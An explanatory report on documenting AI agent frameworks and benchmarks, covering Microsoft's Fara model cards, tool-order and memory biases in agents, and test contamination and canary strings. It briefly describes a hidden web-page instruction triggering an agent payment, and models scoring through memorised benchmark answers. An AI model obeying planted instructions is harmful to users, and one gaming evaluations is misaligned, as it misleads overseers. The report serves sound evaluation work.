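Fara-7B's card does have an out-of-scope section, but it contains only the three brief cautions described earlier. Microsoft gives stricter advice near the end of the card, after the benchmark tables, where "Guidelines for Safe Use" tells users to avoid commercial, high-stakes and regulated uses. A table near the top also lists tasks that Microsoft trained the model to refuse, including medical, legal and financial advice, phishing and large-scale scraping.

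A developer who read only the sections on use could reasonably conclude that Fara-7B was suitable for a paid shopping assistant in English. Shopping is one of the primary uses, and commercial use isn't among the listed exclusions. Microsoft's model catalogue also supports that conclusion, since it lists Fara-7B as "generally available", which in the software industry usually means a finished product. In the launch post, Microsoft invited people to build things "beyond pure research".

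The guidelines also conflict with the primary uses. Microsoft tells users not to share sensitive data, yet it recommends the model for booking travel and managing accounts, which are hard to do without personal details. The card partly addresses this conflict, since Fara-7B should stop at critical points, where a task needs the user's permission or personal information. For example, if the user asks for running shoes, the model should put a pair in the basket and let the user place the order.

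The card for Fara1.5-4B, released six months later, is clearer. Under "Out of scope", Microsoft lists five exclusions:

- languages other than English, because the training data is in English
- high-stakes fields such as law, health and finance, where a wrong action could cause harm
- decisions about people's legal status, housing, employment or credit
- use outside a sandbox with access to sensitive accounts or files
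- commercial or production use without additional testing and safeguards

Most of the limits that were spread across several sections of the earlier card are now in one place, and some come with reasons. The fourth limit is unusual because it rules out a way of setting up the model, whatever the task.

The fifth needs careful reading because elsewhere on the card Microsoft recommends running the model inside MagenticLite "for both research and production". But Microsoft Research's announcement describes MagenticLite as experimental and the whole set as research releases. The statements are compatible if a company does its own testing first and then uses MagenticLite for its sandbox and controls. Someone who reads only the recommendation, though, could take it as approval to go straight to production.

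The benchmark results show why that testing matters. Fara1.5-4B completed 57% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on widely used websites, and 27% of those in WebTailBench, another test of web tasks. For the largest model in the family, Microsoft's model card gives 72% on Online-Mind2Web, while Microsoft Research gives a figure above 90%, and neither document explains the difference.

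Fara1.5 also acts more independently than Fara-7B. Fara-7B was instructed to stop when it reached a critical point. Fara1.5 can complete a purchase or send a message if the user explicitly authorised it beforehand, and stops only when information is missing, the request is ambiguous or the authorisation is lacking. Microsoft made the change so that safety stops wouldn't block useful tasks such as filling in forms. The two models have almost the same list of primary uses, so a developer who read only that list wouldn't learn that the newer one may spend money without a final check.

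### Why a framework is hard to scope

The people who write a framework finish their work before anyone makes the decisions that matter most. Suppose a shop uses a framework to build a customer service agent that can look up orders. The worst likely mistake is a wrong delivery date. If the shop adds a tool for issuing refunds, an agent built on the same framework can give away money. Whether that happens depends on which model controls the tool calls, the largest refund the permissions allow, and how the prompt describes the refund policy, none of which the framework's makers chose.

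Microsoft's documents cover all four choices. Microsoft warns that its results for Magentic-UI, obtained with OpenAI's GPT-4o, may not hold for other models. A single component of Foundry Agent Service offers more than 1,400 connectors to other software, and Microsoft cautions that an agent with many tools may give fragmented or misleading guidance.

Permissions determine whose data an agent can reach. When a Foundry agent searches SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage system, it can open only the files that its current user may open. That would prevent the leak of patient records that Elsayed and Jones's interviewee described, but another connector in the same agent might use the builder's access rights instead. Microsoft trained Fara1.5-4B with a specific prompt, which includes the rules on critical points, and asks developers to copy it exactly. A developer who shortens the prompt can't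 assume that the model will still stop in the same places.

An agent framework can have too many configurations to test them all. With 5 models, 20 tools that can each be on or off, and 3 levels of human approval, there are 5 × 2²⁰ × 3 configurations, or about 15.7 million, and varying the prompts multiplies that number. Microsoft is therefore right that developers must do the final testing, since only they know which configuration they will use.

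Unlike a programming language, an agent framework often has a default setting for whether a person must approve an action before it happens. AutoGen, for example, gave users a chance to confirm before it ran any code, unless a developer changed the setting. Many developers will presumably keep the defaults, so the makers of a framework influence how much supervision the finished agents get. They therefore have more reason to state its scope than the makers of a programming language, who aren't expected to list unsuitable programs, even though both are general tools.

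Makers can document those defaults without knowing anything about the application. They can also test a few typical configurations and publish the results, as Microsoft did for AutoGen. And they can exclude configurations instead of tasks, as the Fara1.5 card does. For example, they might rule out running generated code outside a container, or letting an agent that reads unfamiliar web pages make payments without approval. Without the second rule, a hidden instruction on a page could trigger a payment. This could happen with any model that sometimes follows such instructions, so the makers don't need to know which model a developer will choose.

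Microsoft describes Foundry Agent Service as "use-case agnostic" and explains its limits mainly through examples. In one, a hospital administrator uses an agent to turn procedures and shift policies into an introduction for new nurses, and the personnel department approves the result. Microsoft lists diagnosing patients and prescribing medicine among the scenarios to avoid. Excluding whole industries is less precise than giving such examples. All of these uses are in healthcare, but a mistake in a diagnosis or prescription could kill a patient, while a mistake in the introduction would only need correcting.

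Four of the five industry examples in the Foundry note include a person who reviews the agent's work. The exception is a boutique owner whose agent recommends gifts, where little can go wrong. These examples show Microsoft's intentions better than the phrase "use-case agnostic" does. However, the service doesn't require human review. It also offers a browser tool that works without anyone intervening, and Microsoft's main response to its risks is to warn about them and make the developer liable.

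When a product has several layers, the documents for one layer can also refer readers to those for the next. The *Transparency FAQs* for an automation template built on AutoGen tell users to run their own evaluation and note that AutoGen has its own list of limitations. That list begins with the general faults of language models, which a reader would look up in the model's card. Each document may be accurate about its own layer, but none describes how the layers behave together.

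### What practitioners want on an agent's card

The person who assembles an agent can describe the combination in an agent card like the one Elsayed and Jones sketched. Besides covering the agent's tools, autonomy and access, the card would name its owner and developer and list its inputs, outputs, abilities and expected behaviour.

The entry on autonomy would have three values: task-level, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. A company could use the value to decide how much oversight each agent needs. These labels are too coarse to use on their own. Fara-7B and Fara1.5 might both count as semi-autonomous, although only one of them will complete a purchase that the user authorised earlier. A list of the actions an agent can take without approval would be more informative.

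The practitioners asked for evidence of what an agent can access. Microsoft's documents advise developers to limit access, and a developer can promise to do so, but neither the advice nor the promise shows what a particular agent can reach. Evidence might be a list of the agent's current permissions and a log of the ones it used in the past month. If the shop's customer service agent can read payroll files but never has, the owner can remove that permission before someone exploits it.

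Even a good card covers only one agent's direct connections. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried that their agent might contact another company's agent, which might then contact a third without permission. They therefore also wanted a company-wide inventory of agents, because some employers no longer know how many they have, and a map of the connections between them. The map would show which agents a fault could affect, including those several steps away.

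The survey of executives suggests that documents alone wouldn't satisfy them. About 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of records of what an agent did and why. 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but that figure leaves out the "critical" answers, so it doesn't show that executives care less about oversight. The respondents all help make decisions about AI governance, and people who build agents might have different priorities.

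Elsayed and Jones propose generating agent cards automatically from the platforms on which the agents run, and adding new test results as they arrive. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation for datasheets because answering the questions makes a dataset's creators think. Both positions are reasonable for different parts of a card. Software can keep the list of tools and permissions current, whereas a manually written list can become wrong within minutes if an employee adds a tool. But someone at the shop has to decide, and write down, whether its agent should issue refunds and how large a refund needs a manager's approval.

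## Which biases can an agent framework have, and how could its card state them?

Documents for agent frameworks usually attribute bias to the underlying language model, as Microsoft does in its FAQ for Agent Framework. Microsoft mentions bias only once among the framework's own limitations, when it advises that users should be able to trace agents' decisions and address "any potential issues or biases". It doesn't describe these biases or give a measurement.

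A framework inherits its model's biases. A model that treats two groups of people differently will probably do so inside any framework. The same is true of a model that favors one of several equivalent options, for example by habitually calling the first of two identical weather services. Connecting a different model can change either kind of bias.

But the framework also determines what the model reads before each choice and what happens to its output afterwards. Either can create or enlarge a bias. To measure this added bias, a developer keeps the model fixed and changes one part of the framework, such as the order of the tools. Changing the model while keeping the framework fixed shows how much of the bias is inherited. Often a bias depends on both the model and the framework. For example, a model may favour whichever tool comes first, but this benefits one company only if the framework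 keeps listing that company's tool first.

### How a small gap grows over many steps

Even a purely inherited bias can grow inside an agent, because the framework strings many model calls together. As an illustration, suppose a model completes 98% of steps correctly when the request is in English and 95% when it is in Portuguese. A disaggregated evaluation on the model's card would show a gap of 3 points. For a task with ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, the success rates are:

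$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The gap is now about 22 points, although the model is the same.

The framework could also shrink this gap. If it detected every failed step and retried it once, and the second attempt were independent of the first, the failure rates per step would fall to 0.04% and 0.25%. Success over ten steps would be 99.6% in English and 97.5% in Portuguese. Real retries help less, because a model that misreads a Portuguese word once will probably misread it again. The model's card can't give the number of steps or the retry rule, so only a test of the whole agent would show the final gap.

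### Default prompts and roles

Many frameworks supply a default system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial models with the same demographic information placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models' descriptions of demographic groups were generally more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the placement also affected how they allocated resources. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335 on the paper's bias scale. A framework that copies a user's profile into the system prompt could therefore add bias even if the profile's wording stays the same.

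Default roles can have a similar effect. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), agents received demographic personas unrelated to their tasks, and performance fell by up to 26.2%. This is a good reason to leave irrelevant personal details out of a framework's templates. However, templates are more likely to contain job titles than demographic details, and the result doesn't show how much harm a default such as "You are a helpful analyst" would do.

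### The order of tools and offers

A framework has to list the available tools in some order, perhaps alphabetically or as the developer added them. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether that order affects which tool a model chooses. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests for each group. Seven models each handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

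For each model, they calculated the share of calls that would have to move for the distribution to be even. If there are K options and option i receives a share P of the calls, this is:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

With five options, the score is 0 when each gets a fifth of the calls and 0.8 when one gets them all. The average score for position in the list ranged from 0.168 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.504 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The average score for the tools themselves, regardless of position, ranged from 0.249 to 0.370. Position tended to matter most when no tool was a clear favourite. Framework developers can even out position bias by shuffling the list, but shuffling doesn't remove a preference for a particular tool.

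Newer models still show the effect. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models in August and September 2026 on tools described in the format of MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, every model chose the one listed first in at least 92% of trials. Order mattered far less when the request favoured one tool. When a user wanted to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

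Small details of a tool's description also affected which tool the models chose. When Li, Qiao and Gao changed the name of one email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id", the models chose that tool in only 1–10% of trials. The researchers suggest that the new name implied an ID number instead of an email address. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the effect.

The direction of an order effect can differ between studies of the same model. In some of Li, Qiao and Gao's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked the first of two tools. But Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that it picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. Wang's test of Claude was exploratory, and the two studies used different tasks and prompts. Framework makers therefore need to test a model's order bias with their own prompt and tool format instead of just looking it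 up.

In Wang's main experiment, two small OpenAI models chose the first of two identical listings about 86% of the time. Adding four kinds of empty praise, such as "world-class", to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. In 51% of trials, the smaller model chose a praised tool whose capacity was too small for the task, compared with 16% without the praise. When Wang showed the tools' limits as separate fields and left out the sales text, that model's correct choices rose from 49% to 88%. Framework makers can do the same in the code that passes descriptions to the model.

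Shopping agents have the same problem with products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels to separate the effect of position from the product's appeal. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right two. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share from 4.5% to about five times that. A top-row position offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini.

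Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. The effects also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page, so a framework can't avoid them just by switching to text.

Agents can also be biased towards the first offer they receive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulates a market where customers' agents negotiate with agents for restaurants and contractors. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, the strongest models chose each position about equally often. But every model strongly favoured the first business to send a proposal, accepting its offer in 60–100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage over later proposals at 10 to 30 times. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, as it accepted the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third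 in 13.3%.

This bias depends heavily on the framework, because a model can compare only the offers it has received. If the framework passes on each offer immediately, the agent can buy before a cheaper one arrives, and businesses gain more from replying quickly than from improving their offer. A framework could instead wait until a deadline and present all the offers together in random order. This would remove the advantage of replying quickly, although the model might still favour offers at the top of the list.

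A developer can measure an order effect with a few hundred calls. Suppose a framework offers a model three equivalent tools, in a new random order for each of 300 trials, and the model chooses the first-listed tool 180 times. Without an order effect, it would do so about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(300 × ⅓ × ⅔), or about 8, so an excess of 80 is far too large to be chance. A preference for one tool can't explain the result either, because the random order puts each tool first in about a third of the trials.

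Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a remedy for both position bias and bias towards favourite tools. A small model first selects the tools that can do the job, and the program then picks one at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, the average of the two bias measures fell from 0.380 to 0.094. The filter almost never admitted an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is also wrong when one tool is cheaper or more reliable than the others, because users should want the agent to favour it.

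### What memory keeps

Some frameworks store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents behave when a stored preference is unrelated to the task. In one example, a user likes to skim novels, and the agent chooses a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

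They tested eight models on 105 professional tasks with no memories, with neutral memories, and with irrelevant preferences such as impatience or thrift. They counted how many critical settings changed for the worse compared with the runs without memories. Depending on the model, 5–12% did with neutral memories and 38–83% with irrelevant preferences.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Dabas and colleagues refined the tasks and memories to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers used memories without shared words, the effect fell to 41% of its original size for GPT-5.4, but only to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

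The framework contributes to the bias through how it stores preferences. Dabas and colleagues found that three widely used memory systems often dropped the personal context and kept only a general instruction. For example, "hates waiting for a table at restaurants" might become "prefers speed". The model then lacks the context to identify the preference as irrelevant to a product catalogue.

The risk is concentrated in certain tools. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10% as having settings that such preferences could shift, for example between cheap and expensive or public and private. Dabas and colleagues produced the drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried, but in 3 of 50 unflagged tools. A framework's card could therefore warn about particular settings instead of memory in general.

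### How several agents reach agreement

When agents read each other's answers, the next agent can mistake a slight preference in the first answer for evidence. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, had groups of agents choose among three people of different ages, genders and races in 70 scenarios, such as visa applications. Each agent gave each person a probability and passed on its reasons.

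Li, Gao and Wang measured how uneven the probabilities were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0.267 for a split of 60%, 20% and 20%, and 0.4 for 70%, 20% and 10%. In one four-layer arrangement, the final coefficient was 2.04 times the first agent's for GPT-4o-mini and 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1. Giving the agents different professions didn't stop the rise. In the Agent Framework FAQ, Microsoft suggests adding an agent to keep the others in check. When Li, Gao and Wang added one to review the others' reasoning, bias fell only briefly and only for some models.

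The experiment probably overstates the problem for ordinary work. The prompts told agents to take age, race and gender into account, and the agents had to compare people with no other relevant differences. Also, a higher coefficient only means that the group became more certain, which can happen for good reasons. But the final choices here, in a test with DeepSeek-V3, leaned towards younger people, women and Black people.

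Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains such effects with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the balance of opinion between two options, from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. J is the strength of conformity, h is each agent's own slight preference, and T is the amount of randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. In a large group, each round of discussion changes the balance as follows:

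$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{J m_t + h}{T}\right)$$

Suppose J is 1, h is 0.05, and the group starts evenly split. If T is 2, m settles at about 0.05, so 52.5% of agents support the favoured option. If T is 0.5, m rises to about 0.97 within six or seven rounds, and 98% support it, even though the agents' own preference is just as weak. The turning point is where conformity equals randomness (J = T), although the change is gradual in a small group.

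In a preliminary experiment, Okawa had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choose investments over seven rounds. At low temperatures, an initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds, and returns were lower. Higher temperatures made the group more resistant to this consensus. Okawa's separate experiments on synthetic tasks showed the gradual change that the theory predicts for small groups. Groups of differing agents were also less prone to biased consensus, but mixing agents doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li, Gao and Wang's mixture of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ended at 1.44 times the first agent's value, better than GPT-4o-mini alone but worse than DeepSeek-R1 alone.

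*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that repeated interactions can produce a collective bias among agents that seem unbiased when tested alone, so testing one agent at a time can miss it. The relevant framework defaults are the temperature, the number of rounds, and whether agents commit to an answer before they see the others'.

### When a model acts as judge

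Some frameworks use a model to pick the best of several answers or to check whether a task is complete. Okawa tested groups of six identical judges, all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, on 148 samples from MT-Bench, a test set with human ratings. The judges compared pairs of answers, one from each model, and favoured those from their own. At low temperatures, discussion among the judges turned this preference into a consensus and reduced their agreement with the human ratings. A framework adds this bias when it uses the same model by default to write and judge answers.

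Memory can spread a judge's preferences to later agents. If a judge rewards long answers, the framework stores those answers as good examples, and later agents copy their length. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found this effect with some older models. But a judge's preference for appeals to authority didn't spread in any of the controlled experiments with repeated runs. Card writers shouldn't assume that one kind of bias will spread because another did.

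### Writing the bias entry

Each of these biases needs a different test, and the card should report a figure that matches it.

| Part of the framework | Test | Figure for the card |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt and roles | Run the same tasks with the default prompt, a reworded one and none | Change in success rate, for each group of users |
| Order of tools and offers | Offer equivalent options in random order | Share of choices for each position |
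| Memory | Compare empty memory, neutral entries and irrelevant preferences | Share of settings that change for the worse |
| Agreement between agents | Compare agents working alone with agents facing a wrong majority | How often agents abandon a correct answer |
| Model as judge | Have the judge compare its own model's answers with others that people rated equally good | How often it prefers its own model's answer |

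The fourth test comes from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which warns that behaviour in such tests may not carry over to settings with real stakes.

For a fictional framework called Relay, which connects to a fictional model called Heron, an entry based on the earlier illustration could read:

> **Tool order.** Relay 2.3 lists tools in the order in which the developer added them. On 10 November 2026, we tested it with Heron 2 (October 2026 version), Relay's default prompt, a temperature of 0.5 and no memory. We sent 300 weather requests in English and offered three equivalent tools, in a new random order each time. The model chose the first-listed tool 180 times (60%, 95% confidence interval 54–66%). We would expect about 100 without an order effect. If your tools are equivalent, turning on shuffling can spread calls more evenly. We haven't tested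 other models, other languages, longer tool lists, memory or groups of agents. We recommend rerunning the test script, which comes with Relay, if you change the model or the prompt.

The entry gives both the cause and the figure, so a developer who knows that the best tool is first can leave the order alone. The list of untested conditions is equally important, because without it a reader might assume that the 60% applies to a list of 20 tools. The entry does not cover bias between groups of people, which would need a separate test.

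### Do the results expire?

A model update can make such figures wrong. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Blankenstein and colleagues accessed DeepSeek through a general address that always serves the latest version. The company silently changed the model between runs, which made the results unusually variable, and the researchers had to repeat the tests.

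The objection justifies dating the results and publishing the test, but not omitting the results. A figure for a named version remains true of that version, and anyone with the script can produce a new figure. Rerunning the Relay test takes only 300 short model calls. A change of more than about 8 percentage points in the first tool's share between two runs of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance. Developers who use a hosted model could run the test regularly instead of waiting for an announcement.

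The makers of a framework could run the test on the two or three most common models, and developers could use the same script to test the rest. Allouah and colleagues similarly propose public profiles of each model's preferences as a shopping agent, which buyers and sellers could compare across releases.

Facts about the framework's design stay accurate longer than the measurements. Whichever model a developer connects, Relay will list tools in the order developers added them until its makers change the code. Even if the 60% figure is out of date, developers can still learn from the entry that order could matter and how to turn on shuffling.

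## How is evaluation data documented, and which uses of it are ruled out?

People publish test questions so that others can compare models, but a model trained on those questions can score well without having the skill they were meant to test. Even if a model hasn't trained on the questions, its score can mislead people who take it as proof that the model is fit for a job the test never covered. In the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a web form for researchers who submit datasets to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the conference's organisers warn that people routinely train on benchmarks and sometimes treat clinical imaging datasets as evidence that a model is ready for use.

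### How contamination changes a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them. If the memorised questions are of average difficulty, then:

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,s$$

A model that solves 40% of questions unaided but has memorised half the test scores 70%, which ranks it above a model that solves 60% unaided and has memorised none.

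The formula probably understates the problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded copies of some test items also raises scores on other items from the same benchmark. Dropping the leaked questions therefore doesn't fully correct the score.

Developers can also increase contamination by accident. They usually filter web text for quality, and some filters rank test questions very highly. *Gaperon* (2025) compared four quality filters. If a developer used one of them, the DCLM classifier, to keep only the top 5% of documents, a leaked test question would very likely be kept, making it about 20 times as likely to appear in any given batch of training data. *Gaperon*'s own filter didn't noticeably favour test questions.

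### What a score doesn't measure

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer why characters in picture stories act as they do. In one story, a woman at a formal dinner reaches for her phone, apparently out of curiosity. A later picture shows family photographs on the screen, which suggests she is lonely. The benchmark has 16,092 questions about 1,000 stories.

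Chung and colleagues write that nobody should use the benchmark to infer real people's motives in surveillance, hiring, education or policing, because a model's predictions are uncertain and depend on context. This rules out citing a high score as evidence that a company's interview software can identify applicants' motives.

The labels are another reason for this exclusion. Three graduate students in computer science decided which answers were correct, so a perfect score would mean agreeing with them about characters in stories. Three other students who took the test gave exactly the right set of answers to between 61% and 79% of questions, depending on the task, while the best model did so for 39% overall. The exclusion would still apply to a better model, because even a perfect score would be no evidence about a real applicant's motives. The smile detector was unsuited to detecting emotion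 for a similar reason.

Chung and colleagues put the exclusion in their paper's ethics statement, after the conclusion. In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) propose a more prominent place, a card that documents the benchmark. They define a benchmark as a dataset plus its metrics and processing steps. The card's field for out-of-scope uses covers "applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark". Including interpretations matters because people can misuse a benchmark just by quoting a score, without touching the data.

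The example cards don't make good use of the out-of-scope field. BBQ is a set of 58,492 items that tests whether a model's answers reflect social stereotypes, and its out-of-scope entry is "Deploying models without addressing biases". This is advice about models, and it wouldn't change how anyone read a BBQ score. The card's limitations entry, that BBQ covers only US English and certain kinds of bias, is more helpful. A useful exclusion would follow from those limits, such as that a good BBQ score isn't evidence that a model will treat job applicants fairly in French.

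*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) suggests that benchmark makers list the assumptions behind a test, since they can't predict every way it will be misread. One assumption might be that patients type their own questions to the model. A hospital where nurses would type the questions could then see the mismatch, even if the makers had never considered nurses. Listing assumptions is manageable for the makers, but it relies on the hospital to compare those assumptions with its own plans.

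### What NeurIPS and ACL require

NeurIPS has encouraged authors to supply datasheets or similar documents since its dataset track began in 2021, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025). Authors can put a datasheet in their paper's appendix, but people who download only the data may never see it, and software can't easily search it there.

Croissant, a standard format for describing a dataset in a file that software can read, addresses both problems. Kaggle, Hugging Face and two other hosting sites automatically generate a basic file covering the dataset's name, licence, files and structure. In 2026, NeurIPS also began to require "Responsible AI" fields, which authors must fill in themselves. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, explain that the aim is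 to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions.

| Field | What NeurIPS wants authors to record |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in the data, and uses that the authors advise against |
| Biases | Which groups or situations the data over- or under-represents, and the likely effect on models |
| Sensitive information | Details such as age, health, religion or political beliefs |
| Use cases | What the data measures, the evidence for that, and the uses for which such evidence exists or is missing |
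| Social impact | Benefits, risks of misuse and steps taken against them |
| Synthetic data | Whether software generated any of the data |
| Source datasets | Links to any datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance | How people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data |

The use-case field separates uses that authors have tested from those they haven't, a distinction that Pushkarna and colleagues' participants wanted. NeurIPS also pushes for specific answers. For example, the makers of a medical imaging benchmark with only European data should state that its results don't carry over to other healthcare systems.

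NeurIPS can reject a paper if these fields are missing, and can do so without review if the file is invalid or reviewers can't open the data. Its automatic checker can confirm that the file is valid and reasonably complete, but reviewers have to judge whether the answers are true.

The hosting rules apply to datasets, and NeurIPS exempts submissions that consist of an executable environment. Many agent tests fall under this exemption because the agent has to act in a simulated shop or a copy of a website. Their makers must release the code but may not need a Croissant file, so they may never have to answer the form's question about unsuitable uses. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco et al., 2026) proposes an extension that describes whole evaluations, though its main purpose is to let others reproduce results.

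The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, also questions people who reuse data. ACL Rolling Review, its shared system for reviewing papers, has a checklist covering datasets, models and code. Authors must say whether they used each existing artefact as its makers intended, if the makers specified a use. When authors release something new, they must state its intended use and whether that use fits the terms on which they obtained the original material. A company that built a product from data released only for research would violate those terms.

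Authors can answer "no" to a checklist question and still have their paper accepted if they explain why. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review if authors systematically leave out explanations or references to relevant sections. It also tells reviewers not to penalise authors for admitting limitations. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (ACL Rolling Review, 2025) announced that the organisers would publish the completed checklists with accepted papers, so readers can now check the answers too.

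The checklist gives researchers a reason to look up an artefact's intended use before they publish. But it has no effect if the makers never specified one, and it doesn't apply to companies that train on the data without submitting a paper.

### How a canary string works

Documents addressed to people are no help when software collects training data from millions of web pages. A canary string is a unique text that such software can find. It works as follows:

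1. The makers of a benchmark generate a long random string and put it in every file. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values, so it won't appear elsewhere by chance.
2. They ask anyone who reposts or discusses the questions to include the string.
3. Developers search their training data for the string and delete every document that contains it.
4. After training, anyone can prompt the model for the string. If the model outputs it without access to the web, the string was in the training data.

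The practice of marking evaluation data with a canary string began with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* notes that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string inside their own. A developer who filtered training data for the BIG-bench string would also remove benchmarks they had never heard of.

The deletion in step 3 is voluntary. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, canary strings work only if developers know about them and act on them, and can't stop someone who wants to train on the test. They also fail when a person copies a question into a forum without the string. Some benchmark makers therefore ask people not to repost the questions, or put the files behind a password, which keeps out web crawlers even if the password is public.

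A model's ability to reproduce the string is easy to overinterpret.

| Observation | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs the canary string | At least one document with the string was in the training data | Whether that document contained any test questions |
| The model outputs the test's own code or answers | Those items were in the training data | How much they raised the score |
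| The model can't output the string | Very little | Whether the model trained on copies without the string, or met the string too rarely to memorise it |

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from Gemini's output that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string alone is weak evidence for this, because it also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) quotes a test of 19 BIG-bench tasks in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four.

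Google removes documents that contain known benchmark questions rather than filtering for canary strings. In a reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this method as stronger because it catches a question whether or not the copy includes the string. The commenter would still prefer to use both, which seems right because matching question text works only for benchmarks on the developer's list, and a canary string can protect those the developer missed.

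Filtering can fail even when a developer checks training data for both canary strings and text that matches a test. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it deleted documents from the training data if they contained canary strings, contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, or closely resembled longer tests. The model still reproduces the BIG-bench canary string, and Anthropic's public statements don't explain how.

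For the longer tests, Anthropic compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens and deleted documents with an overlap above 40%. A lightly reworded copy of a test question can get past a rule like this. A 50-token question contains 31 of these runs, and changing one token near the middle alters 20 of them. If overlap means the share of the question's runs that match, a document with the altered question would have an overlap of 35% (11 of 31) and would not be deleted. Longer texts require more changes, and a 200-token question would need six well-spaced tokens changed.

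Anthropic found reworded questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in Claude's training data. In one example, the model had to find a probability as a fraction and add the numerator and denominator. It mistakenly calculated 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic considers this a sign of memorisation. It now asks people who write public tests or publish models' answers to add canary strings.

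### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem describes a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects for a model to repair, and hidden tests check the repair. Companies widely used the benchmark to report progress in coding. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

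Faulty tests were part of the reason. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. If no model could solve these 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%.

A model that has memorised the original repair can supply the missing name, so contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, though OpenAI doesn't claim that memorisation explains all 31 successes. In one problem, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best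 published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

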